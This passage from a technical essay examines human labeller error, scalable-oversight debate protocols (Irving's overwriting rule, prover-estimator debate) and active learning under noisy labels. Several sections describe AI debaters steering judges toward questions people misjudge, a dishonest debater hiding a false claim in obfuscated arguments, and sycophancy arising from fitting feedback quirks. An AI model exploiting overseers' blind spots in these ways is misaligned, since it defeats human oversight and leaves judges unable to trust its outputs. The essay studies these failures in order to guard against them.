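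Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general result. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observed behaviour is $p(R)$. It cannot rule out any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

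More observation doesn't help either, since the result assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations makes it harder to exclude the silly ones, because some silly explanations are very simple. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Another is that they want nothing and just behave that way. Either one takes hardly more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to specify every bias and its size, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

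Reversing an explanation adds almost no complexity. A person who wants $R$ and pursues it imperfectly behaves identically to someone who wants the exact opposite and has the opposite planner. The reversed solution for labellers A, B and C is a small example of this.

In the paper's poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand and calls. She may want money and have worked out that Bob's cards are probably weaker, or she may want to lose to flatter Bob and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would not settle which explanation is right, because people already make many assumptions when they interpret such behaviour.

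The result is less damaging for factual questions. The first theorem is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, and their claim that sensible explanations are complex is a conjecture. More importantly, the theorem applies to an observer who sees only the labeller's behaviour. Someone who wants to know whether a program runs can run it and see whether the labeller was wrong, without any theory of what the labeller wants.

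### Substitutes for the missing answer

As a remedy, Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they go wrong. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Weber-Genzel and colleagues make one such assumption when they treat a labeller's second thoughts as more authoritative than the first, namely that reflection brings people closer to their real view. Behaviour can't confirm this, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

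Gold items replace such an assumption with facts, but they reveal a shared bias only if they include the kind of item it affects. In the table above, fifty gold items in the news style would expose the bias, because labellers would get about 45 of them wrong. Fifty gold items from the other two kinds would show an error rate of 10%. An organiser who picks gold items because their answers are obvious will probably leave out the disguised ads.

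A team of experts with plenty of time can label items that have no obvious answer. Using their labels to measure labeller error assumes that the experts make fewer mistakes than the labellers and, above all, different ones. Suppose an expert labels the ads in the second case perfectly, except that half of the disguised ones fool them too. The labellers' error rate measured against the expert's labels would be 18%, although the true rate is 26%.

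Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, either. Sifar and Srivastava cite studies in which radiologists who looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays agreed at a kappa of only about 0.4. UK AISI lists it as an open question whether extra time or discussion would help people judge AI outputs, and notes that more time per judgment means fewer judgments to train on.

The remaining option is to learn how people err on tasks with known answers and apply the pattern to tasks without them. This is most needed when work is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on some loosely defined research tasks, human approval doesn't indicate that the work is correct. Developers could train an AI system on easier tasks and hope that its good behaviour carries over to harder ones, but they would have to predict whether it does, because nobody can evaluate performance on the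 harder tasks directly.

An error model has the same limitation. When Peters and colleagues applied Apple's model to a new task, its accuracy fell, which they could measure only because experts had checked the ratings there too. An organiser who lacks checked ratings for a new task could at least set aside the hardest tasks with known answers and test whether a model trained on the easier ones predicts people's errors on them. They shouldn't trust a model that fails this test on anything harder. Even if the model passes, they still have to assume that people don't make new kinds of mistakes on tasks where the answers are unknown.

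## The view that errors should be bounded, not predicted

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving assumes only that human mistakes are rare and aims for a procedure that stays safe wherever they occur, so no one has to predict them. The proposal concerns debate, one form of scalable oversight, in which people use AI help to judge work they can't check alone.

In a debate, one AI system, Alice, defends a statement before a human judge, and another, Bob, attacks it. They break the dispute into smaller claims and pursue only one at each step until they reach a question simple enough for the judge to answer. That answer decides who wins, and training rewards the winner.

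*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. Alice writes a large change to a program, and Bob objects that one function returns a wrong value. The two trace their disagreement to the version of a code library that the live system uses, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the change.

A single debate approximates a much larger calculation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the full version as a tree that contains every possible argument and counterargument, with a judgment at the end of every branch. Nobody could run the full tree, but well-trained debaters should reach the same result. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by the judges to average out during training. Systematic mistakes would not, and they would make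 even the full tree give wrong answers.

### The assumption and the overwriting rule

Irving treats the human judges as a function

$$H: X \to \Delta Y$$

where $X$ is the set of questions, $Y$ is the set of answers and $\Delta Y$ is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For one question, $H$ might give "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3.

The assumption is that questions most people get wrong are rare:

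$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[H \text{ is wrong on } x\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over questions and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01. The assumption doesn't specify which questions people get wrong, or why.

A new rule then gives Bob more power. Bob marks some of the possible questions, written $R(x)=1$, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human answer with any other. The marked questions may make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution:

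$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[R(x)=1\right] \le \varepsilon$$

In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing strategy, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds up whichever questions Bob marks. She wins by using that argument if she has one, and if she doesn't, a Bob with unlimited computing power will find a set of overwritten answers that defeats her.

This guards against human mistakes because Bob may mark the set of questions that people actually get wrong. Suppose Alice defends a false statement, which would fail if every answer were correct. Bob can mark those questions, correct the answers and win. The drawback is that Alice also loses when a statement is true but every argument for it depends on a few answers.

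### A small argument tree

In this invented example, Alice argues that new billing software is ready for use. People have answered "yes" to the four questions at the ends of the branches.

- The software is ready if both of these hold:
  - It charges the right amounts, which holds if at least two of these three are true:
    - Sample bill 1 is correct (answer: yes)
    - Sample bill 2 is correct (answer: yes)
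    - Sample bill 3 is correct (answer: yes)
  - It never charges anyone twice, which holds if this is true:
    - The function that blocks repeat payments works (answer: yes)

Suppose each question has a probability of 1% under $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob can overwrite one answer. If he changes the answer about one sample bill, the claim still stands because the other two are enough, but if he changes the last answer to "no", the claim fails. To win, Alice needs more support for that last branch, such as three separate checks of which two must succeed. If Bob could overwrite two answers, she would need a majority of five on each branch.

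Alice has to find different questions whose answers support the same conclusion. Asking more people about the same function wouldn't help, because Bob overwrites the answer to a question no matter how many people gave it.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, worked out how much support of this kind an argument needs. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be bad, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 do, a single bad paper overturns the result, and Bob's chance may be as low as one in fifty. Under their protocol, Alice loses if Bob objects that her argument is this sensitive.

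The chances at each level of a debate multiply, so with three levels and a 1 in 4 chance at each, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. About 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability, while checking every branch would take 970,000 judgments. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgment comes from answers to questions.

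Their protocol protects against a dishonest debater but not a mistaken judge, because it treats the human answer at the end of a branch as correct. The same redundancy would protect against some human errors. If people misjudged 16 of the 66 papers, the majority result would not change, but the redundancy would not help if they misjudged 30 papers that share a flaw.

### Putting the rule into practice

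Bob can't write down a mark for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the statement and before the debate starts. When the debate reaches a question, the organisers ask Cliff whether to reject it. They restore the saved copy each time, so Bob can't change the marks during the debate.

The organisers also draw random questions from $\mu$ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. If Cliff rejects none of 300, they can be 95% confident that the rejection rate is below about 1%. They don't need the correct answers for this check. However, Cliff has to have worked out a great deal in advance. Irving would like to build up the marks gradually during the debate, but hasn't found a way, because different branches can lead to the same questions.

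Real debaters also have limited computing power, and Irving is not confident how much of the result then holds. Alice can exploit these limits with an obfuscated argument. Suppose she says that a very large number is prime and splits this into several claims, each that the number has no factor in a particular range. Both systems can quickly test the number and see that it is not prime, but neither can find the range that contains a factor, so Bob can't point to the false claim.

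Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by having Bob state a probability for each smaller claim. Alice must then show where a probability is too high or too low, and if neither system can locate the flaw, Bob wins. Their method requires that small changes in these probabilities change the conclusion only slightly. It does not solve human error, which a July 2026 version of the paper still lists as future work. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* also lists as an open question whether Bob could block questions that exploit people's systematic biases.

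### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

Irving calls the protocol misleading as stated, because it doesn't specify $\mu$. It could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution, meaning the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. The two could differ enormously, because Alice is rewarded for reaching questions on which people side with her, rightly or wrongly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly argues that training pressure on AI-written research concentrates the remaining mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

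Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and Alice learns to steer debates so that half of them end in that 1%. The judges will then be wrong in half of all debates, even though they are still wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions. More generally, if the error rate on ordinary questions is $\varepsilon$, and no question is more than $K$ times as likely to come up in a debate as it is ordinarily, the error rate in debates is at most $K\varepsilon$. Here $K$ is 50, so keeping the error rate in debates to 1% would require an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary questions.

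Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough for safety. This is clearly right for debate without the overwriting rule, and for a version that limits Bob to 1% of the induced questions. If Bob's limit is also measured over ordinary questions, an all-powerful Bob can mark the entire 1% that people get wrong, and false statements lose. But true statements that depend on questions in that 1% lose too, so the protocol becomes useless rather than unsafe.

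Wei Dai raised the same difficulty in a comment on the post. In his example, the human judges are replaced by an oracle that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops. If $\mu$ gives all programs equal weight, only a tiny fraction of them bear on this question, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer. Alice then wins only if she can prove her case without the oracle.

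Dai asked whether Bob chooses the marks after seeing the statement under debate. Irving's reply doesn't address this example, but in the version with Cliff, Bob does see the statement first. If Bob had to choose earlier, he couldn't aim the marks at that statement, and a win for Alice would no longer show that her argument survives every possible set of errors.

A narrower $\mu$ avoids the problem. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers it uses are wrong. They count that fraction over the computation's own questions, so if an argument uses 200 answers and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, at most two can be wrong. They prove that a single AI system can then convince a checker without an opponent, and that the number of answers to check grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. When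 $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a few hundred random checks would be enough.

The narrower the set of questions, the harder it is to believe the assumption:

| Errors are at most 1% of | How believable this is | What Bob could overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Plausible for some subjects | Perhaps every answer in a debate |
| Questions in all debates combined | Doubtful, because debaters choose them | Perhaps every answer in one debate |
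| Questions in one argument tree | More doubtful, because it must hold for each tree | 1% of that tree's answers |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets an even stricter condition for dialogues between a person and a language model. The error bound has to hold after every possible conversation history, because the model's answers can influence which questions come next.

Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But UK AISI warns that judges' biases are highly correlated between people and over time.

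### How anyone could know ε

Dai also asked how an experiment could measure $\varepsilon$ when many of the important questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and if the organisers also know $\mu$, which is hard to know, they can estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, he said, they can raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on the work they need, then lower it a little.

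The first reply relies on a substitute for ground truth, and experts may share the judges' mistakes, as the previous section discussed. The second finds the largest safety margin that is practical for developers, as Irving says, but doesn't measure human error. If that margin is 1% and people are wrong on 3% of the questions, the guarantee fails and nothing in the procedure reveals it.

When researchers have known the correct answers, they have found error rates well above 1%. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and in 22% of consultancies, where a single AI system argues for one answer. These rates are for whole debates and consultancies, not for the small questions at the ends of branches. Most of the wrong verdicts in debates came from poor arguments by the debater defending the correct answer,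 and judges' inattention contributed to only a quarter of them. The error rate on small questions could therefore be much lower, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

Buhl and colleagues would compare judges' decisions with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, though they admit that the result may not carry over. Because training needs so many judgments, they also plan to use AI models that imitate human judges. They would then also have to bound the difference between the models' judgments and people's. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries in which debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI judges. An error rate measured on people may therefore not apply to the models that imitate them.

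### What an error model can take off the bound

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, wanted a much richer theory of human error. He argued that people make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation in particular produces errors in a predictable direction. The proposal has room for such a theory, because Irving applies the bound only to errors in unknown places and hopes to deal with the others "by other means".

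An error model is one way to do this. In the test on music ratings described earlier, if experts corrected the half of the ratings that Apple's model ranked as most suspect, the share of wrong ratings would fall from about 10% to 2%. With a similar reduction on an argument tree of 100 questions, Alice's argument would have to survive two overwritten answers instead of ten, and many more true statements could pass that test.

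Knowing the direction of an error can help too. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues describe how the tendency to favour what one already believes poses a challenge for scalable oversight. Organisers who record a judge's opinion before a debate would know which way this bias is likely to push the judge, and could give the question to someone with a different opinion. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people probably get wrong.

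Irving has worked on both approaches. He co-wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* and *AI alignment is a human problem*, and in his post he asks for assumptions about people that experiments can verify.

The 2% would hold only for questions like those in the test. Once the organisers screen out the mistakes that an error model can predict, debaters gain most from the ones it misses, and continued training will push them towards those. The organisers would have to keep measuring the remaining error rate on questions from recent debates, using independently checked answers.

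## Why active learning seeks out the questions people get wrong

Training rewards debaters for reaching questions that people get wrong. An active learner can end up asking similar questions without that reward. Uncertainty sampling picks the items nearest the model's decision boundary, where the model gives both classes about the same probability. It typically picks items like an ad that looks half like clickbait and half like a news story, which people are also likely to mislabel. If the same features make an item hard for both the model and people, uncertainty sampling spends the labelling budget on the least reliable answers.

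### How often people and models find the same items hard

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image classifiers on each of two tasks. In FER+, up to ten people had chosen one of eight emotions for each photograph of a face. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. For every test image, Singh and Pakrashi recorded whether the eight models all gave the same label and whether the people did. Their figures imply the following:

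| | People disagreed, when all models agreed | People disagreed, when models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (FER+) | 59% | 88% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10H) | 60% | 84% |

Singh and Pakrashi are mainly concerned with images on which the models agree and people don't. They conclude that a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to human disagreement, since the rank correlation between the two was only 0.24 to 0.55. Active learning has a different problem, because it mainly asks people to label items the model is uncertain about, and people were unanimous on only 12% of the faces and 16% of the objects that split the models. The items people did agree on are the ideal queries, because the label would help the model and people can supply it, but the model's uncertainty doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

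An image counted as split if even one of fifty labellers disagreed with the rest, and disagreement is not the same as error. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) come closer to measuring error in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They asked 480 people to read handwritten digits from MNIST, with about six people per image. A small convolutional network trained on the original labels correctly classified 94% of the images that people read unanimously and 72% of the rest.

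MNIST's labels come from the writing process, so a majority of readers can be wrong. On about 3% of images, most people saw something other than the digit on the label. The models' scores on the unanimous images were the same whether Pavlovic and colleagues used the original labels or the new ones, so almost all of these mistakes seem to be on images that people disagreed about. They would make up about 8% of those images.

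The overlap does not always occur, however. Pavlovic and colleagues repeated the test on artificial images that blend two digits, with computer-generated labels. The same kind of network, trained and scored on those labels, was right on 90% of the images that people agreed about and 88% of the others. People's majority label differed from the computer's on about a third of these images. Human and model difficulty probably overlap most when the model learns from human labels, as it usually does in active learning.

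### What one fallible answer is worth

Treat the labeller as a channel that passes on the true label of item $x$ but flips it with probability $e(x)$, written $e$ for short. Let $p$ be the model's probability that the true label is positive. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no question is its entropy,

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

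The labeller answers "positive" either by passing on a positive label or by flipping a negative one, so the probability of that answer is

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

Before the answer arrives, its entropy is $h(q)$. Someone who already knew the true label would still be unsure whether the labeller had flipped it, which leaves an entropy of $h(e)$. The difference is the part of the answer that depends on the true label. It is also the average amount that the answer reveals about that label:

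$$I = h(q) - h(e)$$

Suppose the model gives one ad a 50% chance of being clickbait, and labellers are wrong about such ads 40% of the time. Then $q$ is 0.5, and an answer provides 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits of information. The model gives another ad an 80% chance, and labellers are wrong about such ads only 5% of the time. Then $q$ is 0.77, and an answer provides 0.78 − 0.29 = 0.49 bits. Uncertainty sampling would query the 50% ad, although labelling it provides about a seventeenth as much information.

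Making up the difference would take many more labels. Even if labellers err independently, it would take at least seventeen answers about the 50% ad to match one answer about the other ad. If the 50% ad itself misleads people, their errors are not independent, and seventeen answers would not be enough.

The table gives the value of one answer, in bits, for other combinations.

| Model's probability | e = 0 | e = 0.05 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.4 |
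|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

In every column, the item at 50% is worth the most. If labellers had the same error rate on all items, their mistakes would make each answer less valuable, but uncertainty sampling would still choose the right item. This fits an experiment in *Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library* (2020), in which corrupting a percentage of the labels reduced the advantage of active learning over random selection but did not remove it. Uncertainty sampling can choose the wrong item when the error rate rises with the model's uncertainty. In the example with two ads, the 50% ad is the better query only if labellers are wrong about it less than about 11% of the time.

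Developers want the label of an ad only as a means to a good classifier. The formula still applies if the learner is choosing between candidate classifiers that each give a definite label. Let $p$ be the combined probability of the candidates that label the ad clickbait. An answer then gives exactly $I$ bits about which candidate is right, because the answer depends on the candidate only through the label that candidate predicts. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) studies this version of the problem and allows the error rate to depend on the true label.

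That extension matters when positives are rare. The labeller in the earlier signal detection example missed 76% of clickbait but falsely flagged only about 1% of harmless ads. If the model starts with a 50% probability that an ad is clickbait, this labeller's answer of "clickbait" should raise it to about 95%, while "harmless" should lower it only to about 43%.

### Labellers who are always wrong, and error rates that are

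The formula gives the same value for $e$ and $1-e$. A labeller who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided that the learner has the correct error rate and reverses the answers. The least useful labeller is wrong half the time. If the learner assigns equal probability to someone being always right and always wrong, that person's answer alone gives no information about an item's label.

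Underestimating labellers' error rate can be worse than not asking them at all. Suppose the learner gives an ad a 50% chance of being clickbait, a labeller says "clickbait", and the learner assumes that labellers are right about such ads 90% of the time. It raises its probability to 90%. If labellers are right only 60% of the time, the probability should be 60%. When a second labeller agrees, the learner goes to 99%. The correct figure is 69% if the two labellers' errors are independent, and lower if they tend to make the same mistakes.

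A standard way to score such probabilities is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the true label, where lower is better. A learner that stays at 50% scores 1. If the labeller's answer warrants 60%, a learner that moves to 60% scores 0.97, and one that moves to 90% scores 1.42. If the answer warrants 90% and the learner only moves to 60%, the mistake does less harm, because it scores 0.80, which is still better than not asking.

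Assuming the wrong error rate also distorts the choice of queries. If the learner assumed that labellers mislabelled the 50% ad only 10% of the time, it would value an answer at 0.53 bits instead of 0.03, and would again prefer that ad to the 80% one. After the answer, the ad would no longer look uncertain, so the learner would have little reason to query it again and discover the mistake. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak describe active learners that do well with the first few labels but later fall behind random sampling, which they take as a sign that the early labels had side-tracked the learners.

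### Items that stay uncertain

So far, $p$ has been the probability of the true label, but a real classifier learns how often labellers choose each answer. If they call a certain kind of ad clickbait 60% of the time, the classifier's prediction for that kind will stay near 60%, however many labels it gets. Its prediction for another kind may be 75% only because nobody has labelled one yet, and a few labels would resolve the uncertainty. Uncertainty sampling still selects the first kind. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this behaviour "noise-seeking" and says it is common in active learning.

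Active learning can favour mislabelled items even when they are not hard. *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* (2021) raised the labels of 5,000 or 10,000 MNIST images by one, so that a 3 became a 4. Two selection rules based on model uncertainty were then likely to pick the mislabelled images. The paper attributes this to the large changes these images caused in the model.

### How many labels a learner needs when labellers err

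Theorists have worked out how much labelling active learning can save under different patterns of error. They usually measure a classifier by its excess error, $\varepsilon$, how much more often it disagrees with the labels than the best classifier of its kind. The simplest case is again a search for a cut-off on a scale, with positive items above it and negative items below.

Under bounded noise, labellers may get any item wrong, but their chance of error on each item is at most a fixed $\beta$, which is below 50%. The search then works almost as it does with perfect labels. Castro and Nowak describe a method that keeps a probability for every possible position of the cut-off and always queries the point that divides the total probability in half. Suppose labellers are wrong 25% of the time, and the answer at the middle of the scale is "positive". The cut-off now has a 75% chance of lying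 in the lower half, so the next query is a third of the way up the scale, instead of a quarter as it would be with perfect labels.

Each answer in this search provides at most 0.19 bits of information, and finding a cut-off among 1,000 items takes about 10 bits. The search therefore needs at least 53 answers on average, compared with ten if labellers never made mistakes. This is still far fewer than the hundreds that random sampling needs.

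Bounded noise is an optimistic assumption, because people usually find items harder the closer they are to the cut-off. Castro and Nowak model this by letting the gap between the error rate and 50% shrink as

$$\tfrac12 - e(x) \propto |x - \theta|^{\kappa-1}$$

where $\theta$ is the cut-off and $\kappa$ describes how quickly items become easier away from it. When $\kappa$ is 1, even items right beside the cut-off have an error rate clearly below 50%. When $\kappa$ is 2, the error rate is 50% at the cut-off and falls in a straight line on either side. Castro and Nowak consider this the most likely case in practice, because small errors in measuring the items would produce it. With a larger $\kappa$, answers are close to coin flips over a wide stretch around the cut-off.

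The third assumption, arbitrary noise, allows any pattern of errors and specifies only that the best available classifier disagrees with a share $\nu$ of the labels. The table compares the number of labels needed to find a cut-off. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the figures show the scale of the saving but can't be used as label budgets.

| Labellers' errors | Random sampling | Active learning | Example for ε = 1% |
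|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded by β | $\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\varepsilon}$ | $\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{(1-2\beta)^2}$ | 200 against 18 (β = 25%) |
| Growing near the cut-off, κ = 2 | $\varepsilon^{-1.5}$ | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | 1,000 against 100 |
| Growing near the cut-off, κ = 10 | $\varepsilon^{-1.9}$ | $\varepsilon^{-1.8}$ | 6,300 against 4,000 |
| Arbitrary | $\frac{\nu+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}$ | 1,100 against 100 (ν = 10%) |

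When noise grows near the cut-off, active learning reduces the number of labels by a factor of $(1/\varepsilon)^{1/\kappa}$. For an excess error $\varepsilon$ of 1%, the factor is 10 when $\kappa$ is 2 but only 1.6 when $\kappa$ is 10, and the advantage disappears as $\kappa$ tends to infinity. An organiser can't look up $\kappa$, and *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes such parameters as "never known in practice".

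Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, explain how a learner can waste queries near the boundary. If labellers are right 60% of the time, a majority vote needs about 65 independent answers to have a 95% chance of being right, and if they are right 51% of the time, it needs about 6,800. Hanneke and Yang's learner therefore drops an item once settling its label has taken too many queries. It also queries similar items instead of asking about the same one repeatedly, which in their setting gives no new information. They proved that this approach saves labels for any kind of classifier with limited flexibility when noise grows near the boundary roughly as Castro and Nowak assume.

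Under arbitrary noise, halving the excess error eventually takes four times as many labels with either active or passive learning. Active learning can still reduce the total by a factor of roughly $1/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the fraction of labels the best classifier disagrees with. That factor is ten when $\nu$ is 10% and about three when it is 30%. Earlier proofs guaranteed this only for some kinds of classifier. In 2025, Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that every kind benefits. The proof concerns the term that dominates when the target error is very small, so it doesn't guarantee a large saving with a modest labelling budget.

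The savings also depend on the kind of problem, even when labels are perfect. If the positive items occupy an unknown 1% of the scale, with negative items on both sides, every answer is "negative" until a query lands among the positives, which takes about a hundred attempts. Hanneke and Yang list such intervals among the problems where active learning offers almost no improvement. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), savings as large as those of the cut-off search typically require a fairly simple classifier and favourable noise.

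### Accuracy against the labels and against the truth

These theorems measure a classifier's error against the labels that people give, so mistakes on hard items add little to it. If 51% of labellers call an ad clickbait, a classifier that labels it harmless disagrees with 51% of labels instead of 49%, so its excess error on that ad is only two percentage points. This is why Hanneke and Yang's learner can drop the hardest items. But if the ad really is clickbait, the classifier has mislabelled it, however evenly the labellers were split.

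The difference is large when $\kappa$ is 2. Suppose the labellers' error rate is 50% at the cut-off and falls by one percentage point for each hundredth of the scale. A classifier that puts the cut-off a tenth of the scale too high has an excess error of 1%, yet it mislabels 10% of all items. To mislabel only 1%, it needs an excess error of 0.01%. By the rates in the table, that takes about 10,000 labels with active learning and a million with random sampling. Active learning saves more labels by this measure, but it needs a hundred times as many as it does for an excess error of 1%.

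The learner finds the cut-off where labellers are evenly split, which may not be the true one. Suppose ads count as clickbait from 0.5 upwards on some scale, but cautious labellers usually say "clickbait" only above 0.6. Most labellers are then wrong about ads between 0.5 and 0.6. An active learner will converge on 0.6, and more labels from the same people will not move it to 0.5. Random sampling leads to the same wrong answer, only more slowly. Hanneke's guarantee for arbitrary noise doesn't help either, because it concerns the classifier that best matches the labels, including the mistakes labellers share.

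### Feedback as a channel of limited capacity

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats human feedback in general, including judgments of chatbot replies, as a channel. In this model, what a person wants first becomes an internal judgment, which then becomes a visible response such as a rating. Each stage can carry only a limited amount of information, and the stage that carries less limits the whole channel. For the labeller who flips answers to the 50% ad 40% of the time, the limit is the 0.03 bits calculated above.

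Cao derives a minimum error rate from this limit. Suppose a person may want any of $M$ equally likely things, each of which calls for a different action, and the feedback carries at most $C$ bits. In the simplest case, where an action is either right or wrong, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

$$P(\text{wrong action}) \ge 1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}$$

With 1,024 possibilities, $\log_2 M$ is 10. The system must be wrong at least 60% of the time if the feedback carries 3 bits, and at least 30% of the time if it carries 6. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so Cao concludes that more labels alone can't bring the error below this minimum.

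In the proof, the system has to work out each target from one piece of feedback about it, with no further clue from the context. More examples of other people's wishes don't help with that, but several independent answers about the same target together carry more information than one, which in effect raises $C$.

Cao also offers an explanation for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter or agree with users. Once a system has learned all it can from feedback about what people want, further training can only fit the quirks of the feedback. This is plausible, but Cao doesn't measure the capacity of any real labeller, and leaves that to future work, along with choosing queries according to how much information people can give in reply.

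## Choosing queries with a model of labeller error

Given the rate at which labellers get each item wrong, a learner could calculate how useful an answer would be before paying a labeller for it. In practice it has to estimate these error rates, which uses up labels that could have trained the classifier. Some methods estimate the rates from an expert's answers or from disagreements between labellers. Others let labellers say that they don't know, or use assumptions from psychology.

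### Paying an expert only where a cheap labeller goes wrong

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, consider medical images that a physician can label at high cost, or a resident can label cheaply but with some mistakes. Their learner trains one classifier for the task and another, called the difference classifier, to predict whether the resident's label would differ from the physician's.

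The learner works in rounds and keeps every task classifier that still fits the labels well. For each new image, it does one of the following:

- If the remaining classifiers agree on the image, it accepts their label and asks nobody.
- If they disagree and the difference classifier predicts different labels, it asks the physician.
- If they disagree and the difference classifier predicts the same label, it asks the resident.

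The two mistakes a difference classifier can make have very different costs. A false alarm wastes some of the physician's time. A miss puts a wrong label into the training data, and if the misses fall on one kind of image, more data will not correct the task classifier. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore train the difference classifier to flag as few images as possible while keeping misses below a small limit $\eta$:

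$$\min\; P(\text{predict "different"}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{predict "same", but the labels differ}) \le \eta$$

They also train it only on images still in dispute, because the learner queries only those. Suppose the remaining task classifiers disagree on 200 of 1,000 images, and the resident would mislabel 30 of those 200. If the difference classifier flags 60 images, including 29 of the 30, the physician labels those 60 and the resident labels the other 140, making one mistake. The physician also has to label the sample that trains the difference classifier.

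Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that the final classifier reproduces the physician's labels almost as well as the best classifier of its kind, provided that some difference classifier has few misses. In theory, training the difference classifier requires a modest number of extra labels. If the best task classifier disagrees with 10% of the physician's labels and the target excess error is 1%, the number of labels for the task grows with a factor of 100, while the number for the difference classifier grows with a factor of only 10.

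If the resident's mistakes are near the decision boundary, most of the saving in physician labelling disappears. As the learner improves, more of the images still in dispute are ones the resident can't label reliably. The difference classifier then flags all of them, and the physician labels about as many as in ordinary active learning. Zhang and Chaudhuri suggest switching to ordinary active learning at that point.

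They report no experiments, and their algorithm is not practical as written. With a tenth of items in dispute and a target error of 1%, its formula requires more than ten million examples to train even a very simple difference classifier. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than necessary, so a working version might need far fewer examples.

*Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) drops the assumption that a difference classifier can model where the labels differ. Its algorithm balances testing the cheap labeller against using their answers, without knowing their accuracy in advance. On corrupted MNIST digits, it matched the accuracy of random sampling with significantly fewer labels.

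Both methods treat the expert's label as the truth. If the physician and the resident share a misconception about certain images, they give those images the same wrong labels, and the difference classifier learns to treat the resident's labels for them as correct.

### Letting labellers decline

In *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) let labellers answer "don't know", and their learner uses those answers to find a cut-off on a scale. It repeatedly queries the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the range that could still contain the cut-off. If the labeller answers "don't know" significantly more often at the middle than at the quarter point, the cut-off is probably closer to the middle, so the learner drops the lowest quarter of the range. It also drops that quarter if the answers at the quarter point are mostly "negative". The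 method doesn't require knowing how often labellers err or decline to answer.

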